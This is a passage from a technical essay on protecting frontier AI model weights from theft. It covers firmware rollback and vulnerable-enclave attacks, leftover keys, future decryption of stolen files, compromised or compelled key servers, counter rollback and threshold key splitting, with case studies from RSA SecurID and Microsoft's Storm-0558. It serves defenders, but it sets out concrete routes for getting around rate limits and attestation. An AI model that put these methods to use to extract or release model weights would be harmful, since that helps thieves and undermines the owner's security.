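Guards and locked doors also don't help against an attack that works over the network. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. An enclave is supposed to withstand their attacker, who controls the host machine and can replace its firmware.

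AMD gives each firmware version its own signing key so that a flaw in old firmware doesn't endanger newer versions. In simplified form, the processor hashes a root secret 234 times to get the secret for version 21, and 235 times to get the secret for version 20. Anyone with version 21's secret can therefore hash it once to get version 20's. Getting version 21's secret from version 20's would require reversing a hash, which is infeasible.

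A thief can load old, flawed firmware and extract the root secret. Since that secret is the start of the chain, the thief can use it to compute the signing key for every version and sign false attestations that the latest firmware is running.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first stage of this attack a "legacy attack" that an update mitigated in 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the extraction of the root secret, AMD replied that no action seemed necessary, because the attacker first has to exploit the older flaw. But that flaw still matters for a key server, because an attacker who controls the machine can put the old firmware back, and the forged attestation won't reveal it.

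A list of approved chips doesn't solve the problem either, since an intruder in the owner's network could attack a listed machine. The simplest defence is to leave AMD's Milan processors off the list. Shen and Qin demonstrated the full attack only on Milan, so newer AMD processors may be safe.

### A retired program that still has permission

The owner's own software can have the same weakness as AMD's old firmware. Suppose version 1 of the loader has a bug that lets someone read its memory with a specially written prompt. The owner fixes the bug, adds version 2's measurement to the access policy and moves every machine to version 2, but leaves version 1's measurement in the policy.

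A thief can then start version 1 in a real enclave. The attestation is valid and the hardware is sound, so the server follows its rules and sends the enclave the data key. The thief then uses the old bug to extract the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack and describe its effects as potentially devastating.

An owner can easily leave an old version of the enclave program permitted. Engineers like to keep an old version available in case the new one fails, and moving 200 enclaves takes time. An owner might also restore last month's access policy from a backup, and the old permission with it. The risk grows if the policy accepts any program signed by the owner's build server, because every version the company has ever signed still has a valid signature. Such a policy needs a minimum version number or a list of withdrawn versions.

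A single cap for all versions wouldn't stop this thief, who needs only one of the day's spare releases. A separate cap for each version works much better. If half the machines have moved to version 2, version 1 needs only about five releases a day. Once the last machine has moved, version 1 needs none, and any further request for it is almost certainly a mistake or an attack. This is one of the few cases where counting requests can distinguish theft from normal use.

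Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise removing an enclave version's access whenever the owner retires that version, even if it has no known flaw. If the owner retires it because of a flaw, access should end immediately. Releasing keys only to approved machines also helps, because the thief can't get the key simply by renting a server and starting the old version there.

None of this works if the thief finds the bug before the owner does. The owner can find every release to the flawed version in the log, but can't tell from it which of those enclaves leaked the key. The safe response is to treat the data key as stolen and replace it.

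### Keys and copies that somebody kept

A thief who finds a saved copy of a key or of the plaintext model doesn't have to deceive the server. An engineer investigating a crash may save the contents of a machine's memory, including the data key. A researcher may keep a plaintext version of the model from training. A customer may save the master key that a CryptoTensors server sent them and still have it after the contract ends. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can defeat the whole system, although their design covers only the model in use.

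A data key is easy to keep. A 256-bit key takes up 64 characters in hexadecimal, so somebody can copy it onto a sheet of paper and carry it out despite any limit on outgoing data. The key and the encrypted file can be stolen at different times. A contractor who writes down a key in March can use it on a backup stolen in June, as long as the owner encrypted that backup under the same key.

The server's log shows nothing unusual, because the key left the server in a legitimate release. The thief makes no request that a rate limit could block. The limit can help only indirectly, by giving the owner a reason to release keys less often.

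That effect could still be worth having. An owner who releases a key ten times a day does so 3,650 times a year. Suppose each release has a one in 10,000 chance of leaving a readable copy behind, in a crash file for example, and that these chances are independent. The probability of at least one leftover copy in a year is then

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^3,650 ≈ 31%

With 1,000 releases a year, the chance falls to about 10%. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and nobody seems to have published a real one, but the calculation shows why a system that restarts constantly is harder to secure.

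Even after the owner changes the data key, a leftover key still opens every old copy. The owner needs a record of which key opens which backup, and has to destroy old backups as well as old keys. Remaining backups should have their own keys, stored separately from the keys that running machines use. Otherwise a key left in a crash file could also open a backup.

Plaintext weights left over from training are harder to protect because there is no key to change, although a cap on outgoing data can slow the theft of such a large file. The owner can destroy the plaintext promptly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest training and finishing the model inside enclaves, so that a readable copy never exists outside them. This would protect the weights better, but they leave the design to others, and training a frontier model would mean extending the enclave across many thousands of accelerators.

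### Keeping the file and waiting

A thief who has only the encrypted weights can put them on a portable drive and wait for a way to decrypt them, a tactic security specialists call "harvest now, decrypt later". Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several developments that might make this possible, including a later break-in at the key server, a mathematical discovery, and quantum computers, which could solve some problems that are infeasible for ordinary machines.

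A stolen model loses value while the thief waits to open it. A thief who opened a five-year-old model in December 2026 would have one that predates ChatGPT. A frontier model usually falls behind within a year or two, while a secret recipe or a spy's name can keep its value for decades. But a model with dangerous abilities stays dangerous after better ones appear, and a model would lose very little value over a wait of a few months.

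The cryptography could fail in several places. The weights are encrypted with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. The cipher scrambles the data in many rounds, designed to leave no mathematical pattern that an attacker could use. Even a large quantum computer would need about 2^128 steps to find a 256-bit key by searching, which is far too many to be practical.

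Public-key encryption relies on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest methods, that calculation is multiplying two prime numbers.

A small example of public-key encryption uses the primes 3 and 11. The public key consists of their product, 33, and the number 3. To encrypt the number 4, the sender computes 4^3 = 64 and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. The recipient's private key is 7, and 31^7 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. Anyone who can work out that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate the private key. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, but a fast enough method for finding them from their product would expose every message ever encrypted this way. A symmetric cipher doesn't depend on a single arithmetic problem like this, whose solution would reveal the key.

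The owner of a model uses both types of cryptography:

| What needs protection | Usual method | What a thief could do if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in storage | Symmetric cipher | Decrypt the stolen file directly |
| Wrapped data key in storage | Symmetric cipher, or public-key encryption in some recovery systems | Recover the data key from a stolen copy |
| Data key on its way to an enclave | Public-key encryption | Recover the data key from a recording |
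| Attestation | Public-key signature | Forge attestations while the server still accepts them |

In the reference design, the server encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key and sends it over an encrypted connection. Such connections normally also use public-key methods to agree on their own keys, so one mathematical discovery might break both layers of encryption. The thief could then decrypt the weights without breaking the cipher on the file.

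A limit on key releases has almost no effect on a thief who records the data key, because the thief makes no requests and recording the same key ten times a day is no more useful than recording it once.

### The findings of December 2026

This risk became less theoretical on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each company had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on, while testing models it had not released. The flaws are mathematical, so a software patch can't remove them. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

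Official statements differed in emphasis. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA notice that warned of a "significant threat" from quantum computing as well as the discoveries. *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a separate joint government statement found no "immediate and widespread threat". British officials confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate threat.

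These statements are compatible, and together they fit the position of someone storing stolen weights fairly well, since a thief willing to wait doesn't need to break the protection immediately.

A news report from the following day suggests that the obstacle may be a lack of computing power. According to *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), Axios reported that the companies haven't broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The US administration asked them to pause the work, and intelligence officials fear China could steal it.

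If that is right, model weights are in more danger than most data. Suppose breaking one recorded key exchange took $10 million of computing. Nobody would spend that to decrypt a record of an ordinary person's shopping, but a state might well spend it to get a model that cost $100 million to train. The thief would need to break only one exchange, because each one carries the same data key.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview had helped find a better attack on a weakened form of AES, the symmetric cipher most owners would use for weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the attack was on AES-128 reduced to seven rounds. The full cipher has ten rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. Anthropic said the result affected no system in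 use. This is mildly reassuring, though the companies have since tested stronger models and haven't said how well those models can attack AES.

### Changing the methods in the right order

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, with the critical ones finishing earlier. They had expected the move to take several years. It will protect only later key exchanges, not one that somebody recorded in January 2027 over the old type of connection.

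The owner should therefore replace the connections first, then re-encrypt the weights under a new data key, and then destroy the files encrypted under the old one. If the owner re-encrypts first, the new key will travel over the old connections until they are replaced, and a thief can record it. After the old files are destroyed, a thief who recorded an old exchange but never copied the old file can at most recover a key to a file that no longer exists. If the thief has both, the owner can only hope that the old encryption holds.

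Attestation may take longer to change because the processor produces the signature. AMD's SEV-SNP uses an elliptic-curve signature, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). Elliptic curves are among the older methods that the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. Changing the signature could require new firmware or new chips. Until then, the owner can make a forged attestation less useful by also requiring a post-quantum certificate that the owner has issued to the machine.

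New methods can fail too. In the same work in July, Anthropic's researchers significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was only a candidate for standardisation, so the discovery did little harm. But it supports the NSA's advice to build systems whose algorithms can be swapped quickly (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

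Two layers of encryption give some protection while the owner makes such a swap. For links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, which protects against a fault in one product. To protect against a mathematical break as well, the two devices must use different kinds of mathematics. The owner could avoid public-key encryption on some links by installing a shared symmetric key at both ends by hand, which is practical for two machines in the same building but much less so for a thousand customers.

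## When the key server is hacked, bribed or compelled

A rate limit is a rule in the key server's software, which compares a counter with a cap before it releases a key. Whoever controls the server can raise the cap, clear the counter or skip the comparison. They can get that control, or get around the rule, in four ways:

- A thief copies the wrapping key out of the server. The thief can then unwrap data keys at home, where no limit applies and no log records it.
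- An intruder or a bribed administrator can't copy the wrapping key but can order the server to use it. Each misuse passes through the server, so there may be a record of it, and it ends when the owner shuts the person out.
- A court or government orders the operator to release a key. In the log, this looks like any other release the operator approved.
- Somebody resets the counter. The server still enforces the cap, but it starts again from zero.

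A hardware security module defends against the first of these but does little about the other three. In two incidents, discovered in 2011 and 2023, attackers obtained secret keys from companies that had strong reasons to guard them well.

### The SecurID theft of 2011

The security company RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that show a new code, typically six digits, about once a minute. The token computes each code from the time and a secret number called a seed. The customer's login server has a copy of the seed and computes the same code. Users log in with the code and a PIN.

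In March 2011, RSA told its customers that attackers had extracted "certain information" about SecurID. According to eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack*, RSA declined to say exactly what they had taken, and the attackers got in with a phishing email and a previously unknown flaw in Adobe software. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board later reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the attackers stole the secret keys that generate the tokens' codes, at a time when tens of millions of people used the tokens.

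Without the seed, a thief who gets ten tries at a four-digit PIN and a six-digit code has a one in a billion chance of logging in. A thief who has the seed can compute the code and only has to guess the PIN, which raises the chance to one in a thousand. The login server still limits wrong tries, but the secret it protects is now much easier to guess. This may be why RSA's *Required Actions for SecurID Installations* urged customers to enforce strong PIN policies, even as the company said the theft didn't enable a successful direct attack on them.

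ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) reported that RSA confirmed in June that attackers had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on the defence company Lockheed Martin. RSA offered some customers new tokens. In *Written Testimony* to Congress, RSA's chairman, Coviello (2011), said he knew of only one organisation where the stolen information had played a part in an attack, and that it had reported the attack as unsuccessful. eWeek reported that the intruders did get into Lockheed's network but took no information.

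RSA discovered the theft itself while the attack was still in progress, which is unusual. Coviello cited a study in which 86% of victims learned of a breach from somebody else. Early discovery let RSA warn its customers, but RSA couldn't get the data back. In these statements, RSA doesn't say how many seeds the attackers took. Coviello counted one later attack, but there may have been more, because a login with a correct code and PIN looks legitimate.

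### A Microsoft key that opened other people's mail

When somebody logs in to Microsoft's email, an identity service signs a short digital pass called a token, and the mail servers accept it if the signature is valid. In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a signing key created in 2016 to make its own tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that multiple sources tie the group to the Chinese government. Google has linked at least one entity connected with the group to the RSA theft.

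The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's Exchange Online checked tokens let it open business and government accounts too. The group could therefore reach essentially any Exchange Online mailbox. It got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

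The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in. The department's security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The department contacted Microsoft on June 16. Microsoft first assumed that the attackers had stolen ordinary credentials or compromised a device, and took ten more days to realise that they were signing tokens with Microsoft's own key.

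Microsoft revoked the key in late June, and the group's attempts to make new tokens then failed. No legitimate system still used the key, so Microsoft could treat every further use as an attack.

According to the Board, how and when the group got the key is still unknown. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, from an insider to a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the most probable source was a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when a program fails. It later admitted that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but didn't correct the public statement until March 2024. The Board also couldn't rule out that the group had taken other keys.

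Microsoft found no sign of a break-in at the identity service. The attackers signed their tokens elsewhere, so a cap on how many tokens the service could sign would have made no difference. A customer noticed the attack only when the attackers used the tokens on Microsoft's mail servers.

A thief with a wrapping key and a copy of the encrypted weights would be harder to notice, because they could decrypt the model on their own hardware without returning to the owner's systems. Revoking the key would also achieve less, because the thief could still use it to decrypt their copy.

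### Setting the counter back

An attacker who can't steal the key or change the cap may still be able to make the server lose its count. Werling, Prein and colleagues demonstrated this on Windows computers in *Hello Again* (2026). Windows allows PINs as short as four digits because a security component limits wrong guesses. By default, the component allows one more try every ten minutes after 32 failures, so trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs takes 69 days.

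On many computers this component stores its count of failures on a separate memory chip. The data is encrypted, but someone with physical access can save an old copy and put it back. Newer machines guard against this with a second counter on the chip, one that is only supposed to go up. Werling and colleagues found ways around that counter in chips from Winbond and in AMD's processors.

| Secret | Time to try every PIN with the limit working | Time with the counter set back |
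|---|---:|---:|
| Four-digit Windows PIN | 69 days | 40 hours |
| Six-digit disk encryption PIN | 19 years | 20 days |

None of the manufacturers has committed to fixing the underlying flaws. Microsoft raised its recommended minimum to six digits.

A key server on a virtual machine can have a similar weakness. Cloud software can save a snapshot of the whole machine, including the counter that tracks key releases, and restore it later. If the model is split into 1,000 pieces, each with its own key, and the server releases at most 20 keys a day, collecting them all should take 50 days. An intruder who can reset the counter by restoring that morning's snapshot after every 20 releases needs 50 rounds, which take less than an hour if each round takes a minute.

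*Rollbaccine* (2025) distinguishes rollback detection from rollback resistance. A system with detection detects when somebody has restored old data, but it may then have to stop, so an attacker can still shut down the service. A system with resistance also recovers a correct state and keeps running. Neither defence helps if the server releases a key before it saves the new count, because an intruder can crash it between the two steps. The server therefore has to save the count first, even though a badly timed crash then wastes one release.

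An attacker can also run several copies of the server at once. If ten copies each keep their own count and allow 20 releases a day, the real limit is 200 a day. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 published designs for Intel's SGX enclaves and found about 20% insecure against this kind of copying. Some of the insecure designs used counters that can't go backwards and were safe against restored data, so a key server needs protection against both attacks.

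### Dividing the wrapping key

The owner can avoid depending on one server by dividing the wrapping key among several. In a threshold scheme, any t of the n servers can use the key together, but no fewer can. The best-known method, by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, encodes the secret as a point on a curve.

Let the secret be 7, with five servers, any three of which must be enough. The owner picks two random numbers, here 2 and 3, and builds the formula

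f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x²

The value at x = 0 is the secret. Server 1 gets f(1), server 2 gets f(2), and so on, which gives the shares 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. The owner then deletes the formula. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three servers can work out where it crosses x = 0. For the first three servers, the calculation is

3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7

A thief who breaks into servers 1 and 2 learns the shares 12 and 23. The third share must be 40 if the secret is 7, 41 if it is 8, and 42 if it is 9. Every possible secret fits the two stolen shares equally well, so the thief has learned nothing about the secret. This holds exactly only if the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number. The prime 101 would work in this example, but real schemes use primes hundreds of bits long.

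The simplest way to use the shares is to send three of them to one machine, which reassembles the wrapping key. That machine then becomes the place to attack. With some public-key methods, the servers never need to reassemble it. Each server raises the encrypted value c to the power of its own share, and a machine combines the results:

(c^12)^3 × (c^23)^(−3) × c^40 = c^7

The machine receives the decrypted data key but not the wrapping key used to decrypt it. Dividing the wrapping key therefore doesn't protect the data key after release.

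The servers must also count requests separately, which makes the overall cap higher than each server's limit. If each of the five contributes to at most 15 releases a day, together they can make 75 contributions. Each release uses three, so the cap is 25 releases a day. An intruder who takes over two servers still can't use the wrapping key alone, but can make those two ignore their limits. Each release then needs only one contribution from the other three servers, which raises the cap to 45.

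### Five servers and one shared flaw

Suppose each server has a 5% chance of falling to an attacker in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of the five fall is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

A single server would fall 5% of the time, so dividing the key makes a successful attack about 43 times less likely.

This assumes that the servers have nothing in common. If they all run the same software, one flaw may open all five. Give such a flaw a 2% chance, and the total becomes

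0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012 ≈ 2.1%

Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw. A single server with the same added flaw would be compromised 6.9% of the time, so the five servers are only about three times safer.

The next table shows how the threshold affects security and availability. It assumes that each server is down 1% of the time, again independently of the others. All the probabilities are illustrative.

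| Servers needed, out of five | Chance of compromise, no shared flaw | With a 2% shared flaw | Time without enough servers, per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 23% | 24% | under a second |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 2 seconds |
| 3 | 0.12% | 2.1% | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.0% | 9 hours |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 18 days |

A single server would be out of service for nearly four days a year, so a scheme that needs three of five servers improves both security and availability. Requiring four or five causes hours or days of outages and adds almost no security if the servers share a flaw. It would be better for the owner to make a shared flaw less likely, for example by using different software, suppliers and administrators for each server. That is expensive because somebody has to write and maintain several key servers that all check attestations correctly.

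Some flaws outside the servers affect all of them. For example, if a thief can forge a convincing attestation, five honest servers will all accept it, just as a single server would.

Dividing the key also helps against legal compulsion if different organisations in different countries run the servers, because an order to one operator then yields only one share. But a government with power over the model's owner can order the owner to request the key as usual, and the request will look legitimate because it comes from an approved machine. To prevent this, some of the operators would need the right to refuse the owner, and the owner would have to accept that they might refuse when it needs the key.

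### Hiding which modules matter

An attacker facing a threshold scheme with five servers has only five targets. *SafetyPin* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and Mazières, 2020), which protects phone backups that users unlock with a PIN, hides the targets among many other servers. In the existing systems the paper describes, a phone typically encrypts its backup key so that any one of five hardware security modules can recover it. An insider who steals one of those modules and extracts its secrets can endanger millions of users.

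SafetyPin's proposed network has 3,100 modules, and each backup depends on 40 of them:

1. The phone encrypts the backup with a random key and divides that key into 40 Shamir shares, any 20 of which are enough.
2. It hashes the PIN with a random salt and uses the result to choose 40 modules.
3. It encrypts one share for each chosen module. The encrypted shares don't reveal which modules can open them.
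4. To recover the backup, the user types the PIN on a new phone, which works out the same 40 modules and asks each for its share.

An attacker without the PIN doesn't know which modules to break into. The design tolerates the compromise of one module in 16, or about 194 of the 3,100. Testing a PIN requires breaking into 20 of the modules assigned to it, so 194 break-ins would cover only nine or ten of the million possible six-digit PINs, or somewhat more if those PINs share modules.

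Dauterman and colleagues built a cluster of 100 modules that cost $20 each. Preparing a backup took 0.37 seconds on a phone, and recovery with 40 modules took 1.01 seconds, not counting the backup file itself. They estimate that 3,100 of these modules, costing about $61,000 in total, could handle a billion recoveries a year. Using 800 high-quality modules instead would cost $14.8 million, or 2.5% of the estimated yearly bill for storing the backups.

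SafetyPin also limits guesses without trusting the operator to count them. The operator must enter every recovery attempt in a log that anyone can inspect, and the modules process an attempt only with proof that it was logged. The modules check random parts of each log update to make sure the operator hasn't altered old entries. The basic version allows one attempt per user.

The operator occasionally has to start a new log, which resets everybody's count. Each module therefore accepts only a fixed number of new logs, such as two years' worth, and then stops working. With one new log a month, a dishonest operator who used up all the resets at once would get about 25 guesses at a user's PIN.

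Dauterman and colleagues are also the only designers here who discuss legal pressure in any detail. A government might order the operator to hand over modules. To open one person's backup without the PIN, it would need so many modules that other users might lose their backups. If it tried the normal recovery process instead, the attempt would appear in the log. Dauterman and colleagues hope that the risk of publicity would deter the government, though it might not deter one that doesn't mind the attention.

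### Weights that load every day

SafetyPin works well for a backup that somebody opens once, perhaps years later, but poorly for model weights that are loaded ten times a day.

The first time a machine loads the model, an intruder on the network can see which 40 modules it contacts. SafetyPin addresses this by making each module destroy its ability to decrypt that backup after use, so a model's owner would need a fresh set of encrypted shares for every start. This is feasible because preparing a set takes less than a second. The owner could prepare ten sets each day to limit the day's starts to ten. However, the machine that prepares the sets needs the data key.

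The hiding also depends on a secret that the attacker can't find. A phone's owner can remember a PIN, but a server that restarts unattended has to read the secret from somewhere. An intruder on that server can read it too, unless the secret is kept in an enclave, in which case the scheme again depends on the enclave.

SafetyPin doesn't protect against an attacker who breaks into the right modules during a recovery. That risk arises perhaps once a year for a phone user, but 3,650 times a year for a model that starts ten times a day, because each start requires a recovery.

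The design would suit an emergency copy of the weights much better than a copy loaded daily. The owner would open the emergency copy only after a disaster, a few people could remember the secret, and any unexpected log entry would be a clear alarm. The log would also be useful for daily loading. If the modules required an outside auditor's signature before each release, as SafetyPin allows, neither the owner nor the cloud provider could release a key in secret.

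### Approval by several people

An intruder may find it easier to attack the people who run the server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several ways to compromise someone who can decrypt the weights or edit the access policy: deceiving them, breaking into their workstation, finding a leaked access token, or recruiting them. If 20 administrators can each change the policy alone, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 18%. If every change needs two administrators, the chance that at least two are compromised is 1.7%.

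The improvement is smaller if the same phishing email reaches all 20, or if the second person approves whatever the first sends. People also can't carefully approve ten routine starts a day for years. Their approval is better reserved for rare actions, such as editing the policy, raising the cap, restoring the server from a snapshot or exporting a key. These requests are few enough that each approver has time to find out why a colleague made one.

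The strength of an approval requirement depends on what enforces it. If the server's ordinary software checks for two signatures, an intruder who controls that software can skip the check, as with the rate limit. It is safer to have the hardware security module check the signatures. The strongest version gives each approver a share of the key, so that the calculation can't succeed without them. The approvers then have to keep their shares safe and be reachable when the owner needs them.

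Requiring approval from several employees does little against legal compulsion, because an order to the company binds them all. As the Microsoft case suggests, it also doesn't help once a thief has copied the complete wrapping key, because the thief can then use the key without anyone's approval.

### A model without a spare key

RAND's SL5 rule against keeping a spare recovery key protects against bribery and compulsion as well as theft. If no spare exists, a thief can't steal it, a bribed employee can't sell it, and a court can't order the company to hand it over. The RSA theft is a warning to suppliers that keep copies of customers' secrets, which they could avoid losing by destroying the copies after delivery.

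The drawback is that a mistake can destroy the model. Fear of an outage can strongly affect decisions about retiring keys, as it did at Microsoft. The company changed its consumer signing keys by hand until 2021, when one of these changes contributed to a major cloud outage. It then stopped changing them altogether and had no alarm for keys that were too old. The stolen key, which Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021, still worked two years later.

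A threshold scheme makes the rule less risky for the owner. On a reasonable reading, the rule forbids a second way to open the model but allows spare shares of the key, so an owner who needs three of five shares could lose two and still open the model. Suppose each server independently has a 1% chance of permanently losing its share before anybody can replace it. With a single server, the owner has a 1 in 100 chance of losing the key. With five servers, the chance is about 1 in 100,000 if any three shares are enough, and about 1 in 20 if all five are needed.

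A single failure can also affect every server. If a bad software update has a one in 1,000 chance of erasing every share, that risk is about 100 times as large as the risk of three separate accidents. The owner can reduce it by updating the servers one at a time and testing each before updating the next.

Whether to keep a spare key as well depends on how much it raises the risk of theft and lowers the risk of loss. Suppose a spare key in a safe has a 0.5% chance a year of reaching a thief who also has the encrypted weights. If theft and loss would be equally bad, the spare is worth keeping only if it lowers the yearly chance of loss by more than 0.5 percentage points. It may well do that for an owner with one key server and a 1% chance of loss, but it can't for an owner with five carefully managed servers, whose chance of loss is already only about 0.1%.

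An owner who counts only its own losses will tend to keep a spare key when the public would be safer without one. Losing a model mostly hurts the owner, who can train another, whereas the theft of a model with dangerous abilities may mostly hurt other people and can't be undone.

If the shares disappear while the model is running, the owner may still be able to recover the weights, because the machines hold them in decrypted form. An enclave could encrypt them under a new key before it shuts down. But the owner would have to build that function into the loader in advance, and an attacker who could trigger it with their own key would get a copy of the model.
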